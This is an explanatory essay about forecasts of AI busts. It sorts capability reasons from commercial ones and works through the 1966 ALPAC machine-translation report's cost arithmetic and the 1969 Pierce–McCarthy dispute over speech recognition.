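# Commercial and Capability Reasons in Accurate Forecasts of AI Busts

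## Two reasons for predicting an AI bust

An AI bust is a sharp fall in sales, investment or funding for a kind of artificial intelligence (AI) after a boom. A bust that cuts money and interest across the whole field is called an AI winter. In the talk *AI*, Gabriel (2024), the founder of a 1980s software company, says that in a winter funding dries up (though usually not completely), companies do worse or close, and the press and the public turn against the subject. A boom leads to a bust only if it ends in disillusionment. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) contrasts such booms with those that deflate slowly while users learn what the technology is good for, and those that turn out to be justified.

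Some people who correctly predicted AI busts said that machines could never do the work their makers promised. Others said that the machines, whatever they might do one day, were not worth their cost to the people buying them. If a machine can never do a task, money spent on that task is lost for good, but a product that only costs too much, makes too many mistakes or fits badly into an office may sell well twenty years later.

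### Booms and busts since 1954

Three products of the early AI booms were machine translation, expert systems and Lisp machines. Machine translation uses computers to translate one human language into another. An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules, which its builders take from human specialists, to a narrow problem such as diagnosing blood infections. A Lisp machine was a 1980s computer built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI at the time.

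- 1954 to 1966. The US government paid for research on machine translation, above all from Russian, until the money dried up after the ALPAC committee's report of 1966.
- The 1970s. Gabriel puts the first major AI winter early in this decade. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, denies that there was one: the AI group of the main American computing society had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Haigh allows that a few elite laboratories may have suffered, which would explain why their members remember a winter.
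- About 1980 to 1988. Expert systems and Lisp machines carried the AI industry from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of past AI forecasts. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, and Gabriel dates the second winter to 1988. Senator has it end in the mid-1990s, while Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, describes a slump of two decades.
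- From about 2011. IBM's Watson program won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and a breakthrough in computer vision followed in 2012. The boom now rests on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code. Senator cites a figure of more than 252 billion dollars for corporate investment in AI in 2024, and describes the boom as still under way.

### Capability and commercial viability

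A capability ceiling is a claim that machines, or machines of a given kind, could never do a task. A system is commercially viable if it is worth more to the buyer than it costs to buy, run, check and maintain, compared with the alternatives. Economists now draw much the same distinction. According to *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), early research on AI and automation mostly measured which tasks a machine could technically do, while more recent work examines when it is profitable for a firm to have the machine do them.

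Commercial viability has three parts. Running cost is the price of each use. Reliability is how often, how badly and how predictably the system fails, which determines what the buyer must spend on checking and repair. Integration cost is the money and work needed to fit the system into existing data, software, staff and routines. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* lists managerial know-how, reorganisation and process redesign among the investments adoption often requires.

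A little algebra shows how the parts combine. Suppose that a person does a task for a cost *h*. The machine does the same task for a running cost *r*, and its errors cost *e* per task to find and put right. The buyer also pays an integration cost *I* once, and spreads it over *N* tasks. The machine pays for itself when

*r* + *e* + *I*/*N* < *h*.

The break-even point is the level of use at which the two sides are equal, so *N* = *I*/(*h* − *r* − *e*). If the combined cost of running the machine and of its errors is at least as high as the person's wage, there is no break-even point, and a firm has no reason to buy the machine, however capable it is.

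Senator lists three problems with expert systems: they were expensive to build and maintain, they were brittle (they gave unreliable results at the edge of what their rules covered), and in large companies they had to be tied closely to the database that handled most of the work. A forecaster in the early 1980s could have correctly given any of these as a reason to expect a bust.

Running cost alone may be a weaker reason to predict a bust than it seems. Anthropic (2025), an AI company that charges business customers by the amount of text its model Claude processes, compared the cost of different tasks with how often customers ran them. Tasks typical of computer and mathematical occupations cost over 50 percent more than sales tasks but dominated use, and costlier tasks were generally used more. Anthropic concluded that price has little effect on which tasks firms automate, and that firms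 choose tasks the model does well and whose results are worth more than they cost. The data cover only customers who had already decided to pay, so they don't show which tasks were never automated because the price was too high. Still, a forecaster who predicts a bust because AI is too expensive also needs to account for what buyers get for their money.

### Sorting a stated reason

In practice the two reasons overlap, because an unreliable machine is also a less capable one. If a program mistranslates one sentence in five, one critic may cite those errors to argue that it cannot translate, while another may argue that correcting them costs more than hiring a translator.

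Engineers can separate reliability from capability to some extent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as changing code or managing databases on their own. It divides reliability into consistency (whether the agent does the same thing when it runs twice), robustness (whether it copes when conditions change a little), predictability (whether it can predict its own failures) and safety (how bad its failures are). To measure consistency, it takes the agent's success rate *p* on each task over repeated runs, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages the result over all tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time at every task scores 0, while one that always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1. Both are 50 percent accurate, but a buyer can give the consistent agent only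 the tasks it is good at, whereas somebody has to check everything the erratic agent does.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Capability and reliability are therefore distinct, and the difference matters to buyers. But an agent that succeeded at every task on every run would be both fully accurate and fully consistent, so complaints about either would stop.

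The falling price of computing also makes it harder to separate commercial reasons from capability reasons. Gabriel recalls that AI researchers of the early 1970s knew they could handle only "toy" problems and blamed their computers, which had about one megabyte of memory. His home computer is now ten thousand times faster. What AI seemed able to do in 1972 was partly limited by what a laboratory could afford.

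Two thought experiments can still help to classify a reason. The price test is whether the objection would disappear if the machine's price fell tenfold and its ability stayed the same. The perfect-machine test is whether the objection would remain if the machine did its task without error. If the answer to either is yes, the reason is commercial. For example, Senator writes that solving the problem of diagnosis with medical expert systems did little for doctors, because diagnosis is a small part of their job. This reason is commercial by the perfect-machine test, since the same objection would have applied to a flawless diagnostic program.

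Two further categories are necessary. A near-term capability limit is a claim that machines cannot do a task yet and will not be able to soon, which leaves open whether they ever could. A mixed reason combines a claim about ability with a claim about worth. The table applies the tests to invented forecasts about one program that reads handwritten insurance forms.

| Invented reason for expecting a bust | Gone at a tenth of the price? | Still there with a perfect machine? | Category |
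|---|---|---|---|
| No computer will ever read handwriting, because reading takes understanding | No | No | Capability ceiling |
| Programs misread one word in five and will go on doing so for ten years | No | No | Near-term capability limit |
| The program costs 3 dollars a form and a clerk costs 2 | Yes | Yes | Commercial viability (running cost) |
| Checking and correcting a form takes a clerk longer than typing it | No | No | Commercial viability (reliability) |
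| Rebuilding the claims database would cost more than the insurer spends on clerks | No | Yes | Commercial viability (integration cost) |
| Programs will not read doctors' handwriting this decade, and on other forms they cost more than a clerk | In part | In part | Mixed |

The table also shows a weakness in the tests. Reliability gets the same two answers as the capability reasons, so the tests cannot tell them apart, and the classification has to depend on the forecaster's wording. The reason is commercial if the forecaster measures errors by what they cost the buyer, in clerks' hours or in lawsuits, and concerns capability if the forecaster says only that the machine falls short of the task. Some real statements will still be borderline, and a conclusion about which kind of reason did better should not depend on them.

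### Judging a forecast

Four questions apply to every forecast of a bust.

1. Did the forecaster record it beforehand?
2. Did the forecaster give a date?
3. What reason did the forecaster state?
4. Did that reason operate when the bust came?

A record is needed because memory is unreliable. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) notes that people unconsciously edit their memories and come to believe that they were right when they were wrong. It therefore uses only the words written at the time and ignores later explanations by the same author. Even a record from the right year may not be a forecast. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains an early and much-quoted description of an "AI winter" that the speaker did not think very likely.

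A forecast of a bust needs a date because without one it can hardly be wrong. *AI evolution*, a Technology's Stories history of AI from 1956 to 1996, observes that the booms have always led to busts. Predicting during a boom that it will end some day repeats that pattern without adding anything about that boom in particular.

The stated reason also needs careful reading. Armstrong and colleagues advise readers to look for the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim, without broadening claims they dislike or narrowing those they favour. For example, "Computers cannot do this" may refer to computers of any kind or only to the programs on sale that year, and the surrounding text usually shows which.

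Whether the stated reason caused the bust is the hardest of the four questions, because a forecaster can correctly predict a bust for the wrong reason. Suppose that sales of the form-reading program collapse because insurers start taking claims online. A forecaster who expected the collapse because no machine would ever read handwriting was right about the bust, but handwriting had nothing to do with it. One way to check is to consider whether the bust would still have happened if the stated reason had been false. Records of what buyers and funders said and did at the time are better evidence, where they survive.

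None of this corrects the selection bias in remembered forecasts. People repeat the warnings that came true and forget the ones that did not. In March 2020, AIhub (2020) brought together seven experts to discuss claims that AI was on the cusp of another winter. The investment of 2024 followed instead, and those warnings now get little attention in accounts of AI's history. Some forecasts will also be right by luck. If forty commentators each pick one of the next ten years at random for a bust, and a bust comes in one of those years, on average four of them will have named the right year.

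A single spectacular success may even count against a forecaster. *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, combined a formal model with two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts. Those data were three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The experts who had correctly made an extreme prediction against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long run. Extreme events are rare, so somebody who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang as saying that people who overreact to signals make such predictions more often. Forecasting interest rates is very different from forecasting AI, and interest-rate forecasters get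 feedback every quarter, but in both fields one correct prediction of a crash is weak evidence of judgement.

Selection has distorted the sample of AI forecasts in more than one direction. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI and thought it might be a "heavily biased sample", partly because most were easy for the collectors to find. He also suspected that early AI scientists who doubted rapid progress had less motive to write about it than the optimists, and those who didn't write left no forecasts to check.

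The most damaging bias for this comparison would be one that affects the two kinds of reasons differently, and there probably is one. People tend to retell failed claims that something could never happen, because they make good stories. Armstrong and colleagues begin their classification of predictions with a Boeing engineer who declared, of an aircraft that held ten people, that nobody would ever build a bigger one. A failed warning that some product would cost too much to maintain is much less memorable. A collection drawn from memory will therefore include many wrong predictions about the limits of capability and few wrong commercial warnings, which will make commercial reasons look more reliable than they are. Deliberately searching for commercial warnings that failed and claims about capability limits that held up would partly correct this. Even then, the surviving cases can't give a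 success rate for either kind of reason, because nobody knows how many warnings have been forgotten.

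## The 1966 case against machine translation

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel estimated that in 1952 machine translation research worldwide occupied about three full-time workers and cost about 10,000 dollars. By 1958 it occupied more than 200 and cost 3 million dollars. Bar-Hillel had taken up the subject at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1951 and organised its first conference the next year. In the autumn of 1958 he toured most of the large American research groups. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), he told the US Office of Naval Research that the field's most ambitious goal was unreasonable. He gave the full argument in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960).

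### The box in the pen

The goal was a program that would translate as well as an experienced translator, with no human help. Bar-Hillel called this fully automatic, high quality translation, and he argued against it with a short passage from a children's story. A boy named John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." In English, a pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. A program translating into a language with separate words for the two has to choose one. Human readers choose without hesitation because they know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a fountain pen.

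Dictionaries and grammars do not supply that kind of knowledge. Neighbouring words do not supply it either, although many researchers hoped they would settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. Bar-Hillel compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". The words are the same, so a program that looked only at which words were nearby would give "pen" the same meaning in both and get one of them wrong.

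Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that somebody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this hopeless, since the machine would need a universal encyclopaedia, and even that would not be enough. A person who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five and fewer than nine, without having memorised either fact. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would. Bar-Hillel conceded that sentences like the one about the pen might be rare in scientific writing, and that a whole article might not contain one. But if they occurred at all, a person would have to check everything the machine translated.

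Bar-Hillel believed he had an almost complete demonstration that the goal was out of reach "not only in the near future but altogether", and wrote that no "existing or imaginable" program could work out the meaning of "pen". He was wrong about this limit on capability, since current language models routinely handle sentences of this kind. Elsewhere in the same work, he ruled the goal out only for the foreseeable future. He also wrote that he did not believe machines would ever translate consistently well unless their programs allowed them to learn, and he deliberately left learning machines out of his survey. The most reasonable reading is that his claim covered only programs whose makers write in all the rules and facts by hand. That narrower claim has held up much better, because the systems that now resolve such ambiguities learned to do so from very large amounts of text.

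### Bar-Hillel on the cost of post-editing

Bar-Hillel wanted work on machine translation to continue, with the aim of a partnership between the machine and a post-editor, a person who corrects its output. He also considered the cost. Human translation from Russian into English cost between 1 and 3 cents a word in the United States. Typing the Russian text into the machine without mistakes might cost half a cent a word, and he thought editing was unlikely to cost less than half as much as human translation in the near future.

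If human translation cost 1 cent a word, editing and typing would therefore use up the whole cent and leave nothing for the computer. If it cost 3 cents, they would leave 1 cent. He concluded from this that a commercial service would need a machine that could read print, which might cut the cost of input to a twentieth of a cent.

Bar-Hillel, who made the best-known capability argument against machine translation, was nevertheless optimistic about its commercial prospects. He wrote that, with better coordination and a short period of subsidy, translation centres could be making considerable use of computers at competitive cost within three to five years. Two years later he had changed his mind. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, published in the *Times Literary Supplement*, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that no combination of machine and post-editor was economically feasible, and that none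 was likely to be soon unless researchers gave the partnership much more thought. His earlier forecast did prove too optimistic. The US Air Force opened a translation centre within the three to five years, but its costs became the main evidence in the case against the technology.

### The ALPAC committee

The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation for about a decade when they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964, and published the committee's findings as *Language and Machines* (1966).

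The chairman was John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who later wrote an equally sceptical letter about speech recognition. The members were the psychologist John B. Carroll, the linguists Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett (who resigned before the writing began), the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation. According to *ALPAC*, a history of the committee by Hutchins (1996), both had left the field disappointed with its progress.

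The committee saw two possible grounds for publicly funding the research: that it was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or that it clearly promised early savings, better performance or a way to meet a practical need. Because the agencies had mostly paid for practical results, the committee judged the work on the second ground. This made the inquiry largely commercial from the start and led the committee to study the whole business of translation before it considered machines.

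The committee found that translation was a small field with more translators than work. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government agency that sent documents to specialists working part-time at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The government spent about 13 million dollars a year on translation, and about 20 million over ten years on machine translation and related research. The committee met no intelligence organisation that wanted more money for human translators. It also found that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less.

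### An office that translated 100,000 words a day

The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, in Ohio, had been running a machine translation service since February 1964. Its 43 staff, including post-editors, produced about 100,000 words a day. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little studied the service, and the committee compared the firm's figures with those for other ways of translating Russian into English.

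| Route | Dollars per 1,000 Russian words | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The division's own translators | 40 | No figure |
| Machine output with post-editing | 36 | 109 days on average, 44 for urgent documents |
| Outside contractors | 33 | Usually 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| JPRS | 21.60 | 50 pages in 15 days |

The committee said it could not understand why the division did not simply use JPRS. Seven editors also ranked ten translations without knowing where they came from, and on the whole preferred those from JPRS. This ranking is weak evidence, because the difference was not statistically significant and the document that lowered the Air Force's score most was an unedited human draft, not a machine translation.

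Of the 36 dollars, typing the text in, running the machine and printing the result cost 7.63 dollars, and post-editing cost about 11 dollars, or 31 percent of the total. Together these steps cost about 19 dollars, less than the 23 dollars that the division's own translators cost for the same stage. Assembling the final pages with their figures and equations cost about 14 dollars more, while contractors spent only 5.40 dollars on that step. The delays also came from the office, where documents queued between operations.

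These figures understate the cost of machine translation because they leave out overhead and the price of the equipment. Even so, much of the service's delay and expense came from the production steps around the computer. A better translation program would have reduced the cost of post-editing but not the cost of assembling the pages.

The committee also tested post-editing by giving 23 translators one Russian passage to translate and another to correct from machine output. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks, but the four fastest translators were 34 percent slower when post-editing, while the four slowest were 37 percent faster. Eight found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, and most of the rest found it about the same. Still, 11 said they would do it regularly for less pay, six of them for half their usual rate or less. A buyer could have saved money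 by hiring them at those rates, but the savings might not have lasted, because post-editing was no faster on average and the translators would have earned less for the same hours.

### The cost of the reader's time

An agency could skip the post-editor and give its analysts the raw output. In 1962, Bar-Hillel had already roughly estimated what this would cost. He supposed that a hundred scientists each wanted to read a page that took six minutes to read in a good translation and twelve in a machine translation. Using the machine would save two hours of a translator's time but waste ten hours of the scientists' time, at a cost of 10 pounds.

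The committee turned the same idea into a formula in its ninth appendix. The saving from using raw machine output, in dollars per 1,000 words, is

*S* = *CH* − *CM* − *WN*(*TM* − *TH*).

The committee set *CH*, the cost of human translation, at JPRS's price of 21.60 dollars, and *CM*, the cost of machine translation, at 7.63 dollars. It set *W*, the hourly cost of a reader, at 10 dollars. *TM* and *TH* are the hours it takes to read 1,000 words of the machine and human translations, which it set at 0.16 and 0.08, and *N* is the number of readers. Machine translation therefore saves 13.97 dollars before anyone reads it, but each reader's extra time costs 80 cents, so the break-even point is 13.97 divided by 0.80, or about 17.5 readers.

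Machine translation becomes less economical as a document gains readers, because uncorrected errors add a cost for each reader, while a human translator is paid only once. The machine is therefore worth using only for documents with at most 17 readers. More use usually makes a machine more economical by spreading its integration cost.

In one agency, about 90 percent of translated documents went out in 175 copies. The committee calculated that an agency translating 11 million Russian words a year would lose more than $1.2 million by giving its analysts raw machine output for those documents. Some of the committee's arithmetic was careless and doesn't match its own formula.

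| Readers | Saving by the formula, dollars | Saving as printed, dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.17 | 13.17 |
| 17 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 18 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| 80 | −50.03 | −40.13 |
| 175 | −126.03 | −127.03 |
| 615 | −478.03 | −478.13 |

None of these errors changes a sign. The inputs contain two more mistakes, which have opposite effects on the break-even point. A salary of 12,000 dollars over 220 days comes to 54.55 dollars a day, not the printed 60. Correcting this lowers *W* to about 9.09 and raises the break-even point to just over 19 readers. The committee also counted costs per 1,000 Russian words but reading time per 1,000 English words, although it estimated elsewhere that 1,000 Russian words become 1,350 English ones. Correcting both mistakes gives a break-even point of about 14 readers.

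The most important assumption is that raw output takes twice as long to read. It came from an experiment by Carroll, whose subjects timed themselves as they read and rated single sentences out of order. The committee also had another measurement. The American Institutes for Research had given people whole documents from the Air Force's system, and physics readers were only 21 percent slower with raw output than with human translation. "21 percent slower" is ambiguous, so the break-even point moves from 17.5 readers to about 83 if reading time rose by 21 percent, or to about 66 if reading speed fell by 21 percent. Correcting the two mistakes as well gives a range of about 54 to 68.

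So the committee chose the figure that was less favorable to machine translation. Using the other figure makes the limit roughly four times as high, but still well below 175. For a document with 175 readers, raw output would have become more expensive than a human translation if it was more than about 10 percent slower to read.

However, people may not have read all 175 copies. The committee worried about translations that nobody read and recommended research into this. If people read only one copy in ten, the usual document had 17 or 18 readers, which is the break-even point on the committee's own figures. With the 21 percent figure and the other inputs as printed, the machine would have been cheaper if people read fewer than about two copies in five.

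The formula counts the cost of slow reading but not of misunderstanding. The physics readers of raw output were 10 percent less accurate, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The formula also ignores the value of getting a translation quickly. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly used unedited translations in the mid-1960s. These cost no less than human translations but arrived much sooner. The formula is best taken as a strong argument against sending raw output to many readers, but a weak one against giving it to a few specialists who need it quickly.

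### What the committee said about capability

Most of the committee's case was about commercial viability. Buyers had a good alternative because there was a surplus of translators. The Air Force's bills were a running cost, the queues in its office were an integration problem, and readers lost time because the output was unreliable.

The committee also made claims about near-term capability. It wrote that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in "immediate prospect". It considered a sudden success possible but very unlikely. It quoted Victor Yngve, the head of MIT's machine translation project, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, though nobody could tell when. The committee came closest to claiming a permanent limit when it remarked that machines were probably inappropriate for literary and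 very high quality diplomatic translation, though it may have meant only the machines of the day.

The first of these claims depended partly on a definition. The committee counted a translation as machine translation only if no person edited it, which excluded the Air Force's 100,000 words a day and Georgetown University's project, which had turned to post-editing in 1962 after eight years of work. Under a looser definition, the committee would have had to say that machine translation existed but was poor value.

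An early draft, the National Academy of Sciences' *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing*, discusses the poor state of machine translation first and the lack of need for it second. The published version begins with the number and pay of translators and does not discuss machine translation until page 19. In both versions, the committee conceded that it might have taken a different attitude if there had been a pressing need. By that reasoning, the commercial judgement was decisive, since the same weak machines might have deserved more money if translators had been scarce.

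The committee was also right about the near-term limit. After its report was published, Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, predicted that freely usable machine translation would arrive within four or five years. Machine translation of general text that most readers could use without an editor took decades longer. The committee's forecast was safer than Macdonald's because it gave no date, but it was right where the two disagreed. Its success is therefore not evidence for commercial reasoning alone.

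### Hutchins's objections

Hutchins accepts that the committee was right to be sceptical, because the translations were poor and did not seem to justify the money. His most serious objection is that it considered only the needs of the US government and its scientists, and almost only translation from Russian. It overlooked companies selling abroad and every country whose language was not English. The surplus of translators in Washington was local, so the committee could not conclude from it that machine translation had no market anywhere. The committee did answer the question three US agencies had asked, and its commercial findings were sound for those agencies, but it had not shown that they applied to other buyers.

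Another objection is that the committee compared unlike things. It printed passages on space biology from four translation systems next to sentences from a famous 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the older output was more readable. But the demonstration's designers had built it to handle only a small set of sentences, while the four systems, two of them still experimental, were translating an article nobody had prepared them for. The comparison was a fair warning against trusting demonstrations, but it was not evidence that the field had gone backwards.

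Hutchins also disputes the $20 million cost. That figure included $59,000 for the committee itself and more than $1.3 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation, and much of the Air Force's share probably went on computer equipment. He puts the true figure nearer $12 million or $13 million, though the return was poor on either figure. Finally, he faults the committee's treatment of the post-editing test. The results were mixed, but in the main text the committee quoted at length a translator who had found the work as slow as starting from scratch.

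The committee was more favorable to using computers to help human translators. The West German armed forces had tried giving translators a computer-made glossary of the technical terms in each text. Translators took 66 percent longer on average without the glossary. The experiment involved four translators and was smaller than the committee's own, but the committee still recommended more work on such aids. It estimated that translating 11 million words with machine aids would have cost about $310,000, compared with $240,000 from JPRS. It expected the translations to be better and thought that was worth the extra money.

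### Did the report cause the bust?

The committee was advising the agencies that funded the research, so its forecast could be partly self-fulfilling. In a covering letter of July 1966, Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy's committee on science and public policy, passed on a fear that agencies might react by cutting work on practical translation and also ending support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. To prevent this, Pierce proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics.

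According to Hutchins, publication ended substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that the field had failed. But he thinks people can exaggerate the effect, because several projects had already closed. Those at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, while Georgetown received no money after 1963. Other projects continued, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960* (Josselson, 1971), a review of the field by the head of the Wayne State project, describes machine translation in one of its opening headings as a symbiosis between people and machines.

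The committee's own list of grants shows that some funding had fallen or ended before the committee began work in 1964, but at least one major sponsor had not given up. Air Force spending fell from 1.5 million dollars in 1959 to 561,000 in 1962. It then rose to about 2 million in 1964, the year the Ohio service became fully operational, and dropped to 680,000 in 1965. The CIA's direct grants to Georgetown ended in 1963. The National Science Foundation awarded about 1.5 million dollars in 1964, more than the year before.

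Some decline was therefore likely even without the report. The report probably made the decline deeper and longer, and spread it to sponsors who were still paying. This affects how much credit the committee deserves as a forecaster. Its commercial reasons did contribute to the bust, since agencies that had asked whether the work was worth its cost were told it was not. But those reasons had an effect partly because the committee itself presented them to the agencies. An outsider who had published the same reasons in 1964 and been ignored would have provided a cleaner test of whether cost and lack of need were enough to end the boom.

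### Machine translation after 1966

The committee printed output from four systems. One came from Peter Toma, a former member of the Georgetown project, and Hutchins identifies it as a forerunner of Systran. The Air Force adopted Systran in 1970, and the European Commission, which had to publish in several official languages, acquired it in 1976. Some of the buyers the committee had left out were willing to pay for imperfect translations.

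A different counterexample came from Canada, where a system called METEO began translating public weather forecasts from English into French in 1977. Weather forecasts use few words and repeat the same sentence patterns, so a program could cover nearly all of them. The committee had mentioned in a footnote that machines could translate simple or selected text very well, and had dismissed this as of "no practical" significance. Yet this ability was very useful to Canada, which had to issue the same kind of bulletin in two languages every day. The committee correctly described what the machines could do but misjudged the market, because it failed to imagine who would want it.

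The committee's formula also helps explain why general translation took so much longer to pay. Cheaper computing alone could not have made raw output pay, because the machine's price was already a small part of the total cost. Even if the machine had been free in 1966, the break-even point would have risen only from 17.5 readers to 27.

The same holds at prices closer to today's. Suppose a human translation costs 100 dollars per 1,000 words, a machine translation costs 10 cents, and a reader's time costs 60 dollars an hour. If the machine translation still took twice as long to read as the human one, the break-even point would be about 21 readers, hardly better than in 1966. If it took 5 percent longer, the break-even point would be about 416. If it took no longer, the machine would be cheaper for any number of readers. The objection was commercial, but overcoming it depends almost entirely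 on improving what the machine can do.

The formula leaves out the cost of errors that readers miss because the translation is fluent. Bar-Hillel warned in 1960 against smooth output that was right about 95 percent of the time, because readers would have few clues about which sentences were wrong. Readers slow down at a garbled sentence but can read a fluent mistranslation as quickly as a correct one. Where a mistake could do serious harm, as in a contract or a drug label, the buyer still needs a post-editor to compare the translation with the original. With the machine's own price close to zero, using a post-editor saves money once correcting a text takes less time than translating it. The committee's 23 translators had taken exactly the same time to do each.

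## Speech recognition from 1969 to 1990s dictation software

In speech recognition, a computer converts spoken words into text or commands. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had chaired the ALPAC committee, attacked the field in "Whither Speech Recognition?", an October 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He thought researchers worked on it because it was glamorous and easy to fund. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, a history of the period, quotes him comparing its attraction to that of "extracting gold from the sea". The letter made claims about both what machines could do and what was worth paying for.

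### Pierce's two claims and McCarthy's reply

Pierce's first claim was that a general phonetic typewriter, a machine that would type whatever anybody said to it, was "simply impossible" unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. He argued that people do not recognise speech sound by sound, or even word by word, but have a general sense of what a conversation is about and guess the rest. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a retrospective that borrows Pierce's title, repeats his example of a noisy train, where native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. The foreigner hears the same sounds, so the difference must lie in knowledge of the language.

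Pierce made a conditional claim about capability. He left open whether a machine could ever have such intelligence, but nobody in 1969 knew how to build one, so in practice he was telling funders that the goal was out of reach.

Pierce's second claim was about more limited machines. He estimated that recognisers got about 95 percent of words right with a small vocabulary and a few speakers, and he saw no economically sound use for them. He also doubted that people needed to talk to computers at all, since keyboards, punched cards and screens worked well. He wrote that talking to a computer was like controlling a car with reins. That objection would apply equally to a recogniser that never made a mistake, so it is commercial by the perfect-machine test.

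John McCarthy, who had invented Lisp and founded Stanford's AI laboratory, drafted a reply to Pierce in November 1969. He accepted that speakers leave out many sounds, and that typing their words in standard English often requires understanding. But he argued that nobody yet knew how much spoken English a machine could transcribe from sounds and grammar alone, and that people might be able to use a rough phonetic transcript. He also argued that people giving orders to a computer say only a few kinds of thing, and that a program can use that restriction as well as a human listener can. McCarthy added that most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type, a possible advantage that Pierce had not conceded.

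The two men nearly agreed about the machines of the day. McCarthy wrote that a large computer, the PDP-10, could recognise 100 words in real time with 95 percent accuracy, and he conceded that this was not good enough. If errors are independent, 95 percent accuracy means getting a whole ten-word sentence right only about 60 percent of the time. He expected that computers ten times as powerful, a screen displaying the recognised words, and a few more years of work would make speech recognition economically useful for limited jobs, such as giving commands to a shared computer.

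McCarthy suspected that Pierce was really writing for the people who funded the research, and noted that Pierce had already ended Bell Laboratories' own work. Furui links the letter to that decision and adds that a visitor from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted the work a few years later. In an obituary of the IBM speech researcher Frederick Jelinek, Liberman writes that Pierce's two interventions halted most American research on translation and speech. Any halt in speech research must have been brief, because the Defense Department began a large programme in 1971 and IBM set up a research group in 1972.

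### Recognisers for people with their hands full

Factories provided the first evidence against Pierce's economic claim. According to The Economist's *Computers learn to talk*, which a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in June 1979, Threshold Technology of New Jersey had sold more than 500 recognition systems. Most went to quality control and sorting, where workers could say "pass" or "fail", or say where an item should go, without putting it down.

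Most products on sale recognised only single words or short phrases, but they made fewer mistakes than the recognisers of 1969. In tests for air traffic control in the mid-1970s, 12 people spoke more than 46,000 words of a data-entry language to a word recogniser. It got about 1 percent of them wrong. At that rate, a sequence of ten words would be entirely correct about 90 percent of the time.

Pierce had compared speech with a keyboard, which was the wrong comparison for people whose hands were busy. His committee had similarly overlooked customers like Canada's weather service. Still, 500 systems made a small market, and sales figures are not evidence that every buyer saved money. Pierce was wrong to see no sound use for limited recognisers, though he would have been right through the 1970s had he claimed only that they had few uses.

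Experts disagreed about how close computers were to understanding continuous speech, which has no pauses between words. Some told *The Economist* that a real conversation with a computer was 20 years away. An engineer at Dialogue Systems, a Massachusetts company, thought that computers could already understand continuous speech and that the only obstacle was the price of processing power.

### The DARPA speech programme

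By then, the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, had spent five years on continuous speech recognition. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Pierce chaired that committee too, and Roberts recalled him saying that nobody could make a computer understand human speech. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to continue the programme for another five.

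Roberts wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. A study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University thought this unrealistic and recommended smaller targets. According to KubeDojo, the group proposed that by 1976 a system should accept continuous speech from cooperative speakers using a good microphone in a quiet room. It needed a vocabulary of only about 1,000 words, and its makers could restrict users to an artificial grammar and one kind of task. It should make semantic errors, misinterpretations that would cause the machine to do the wrong thing, less than 10 percent of the time.

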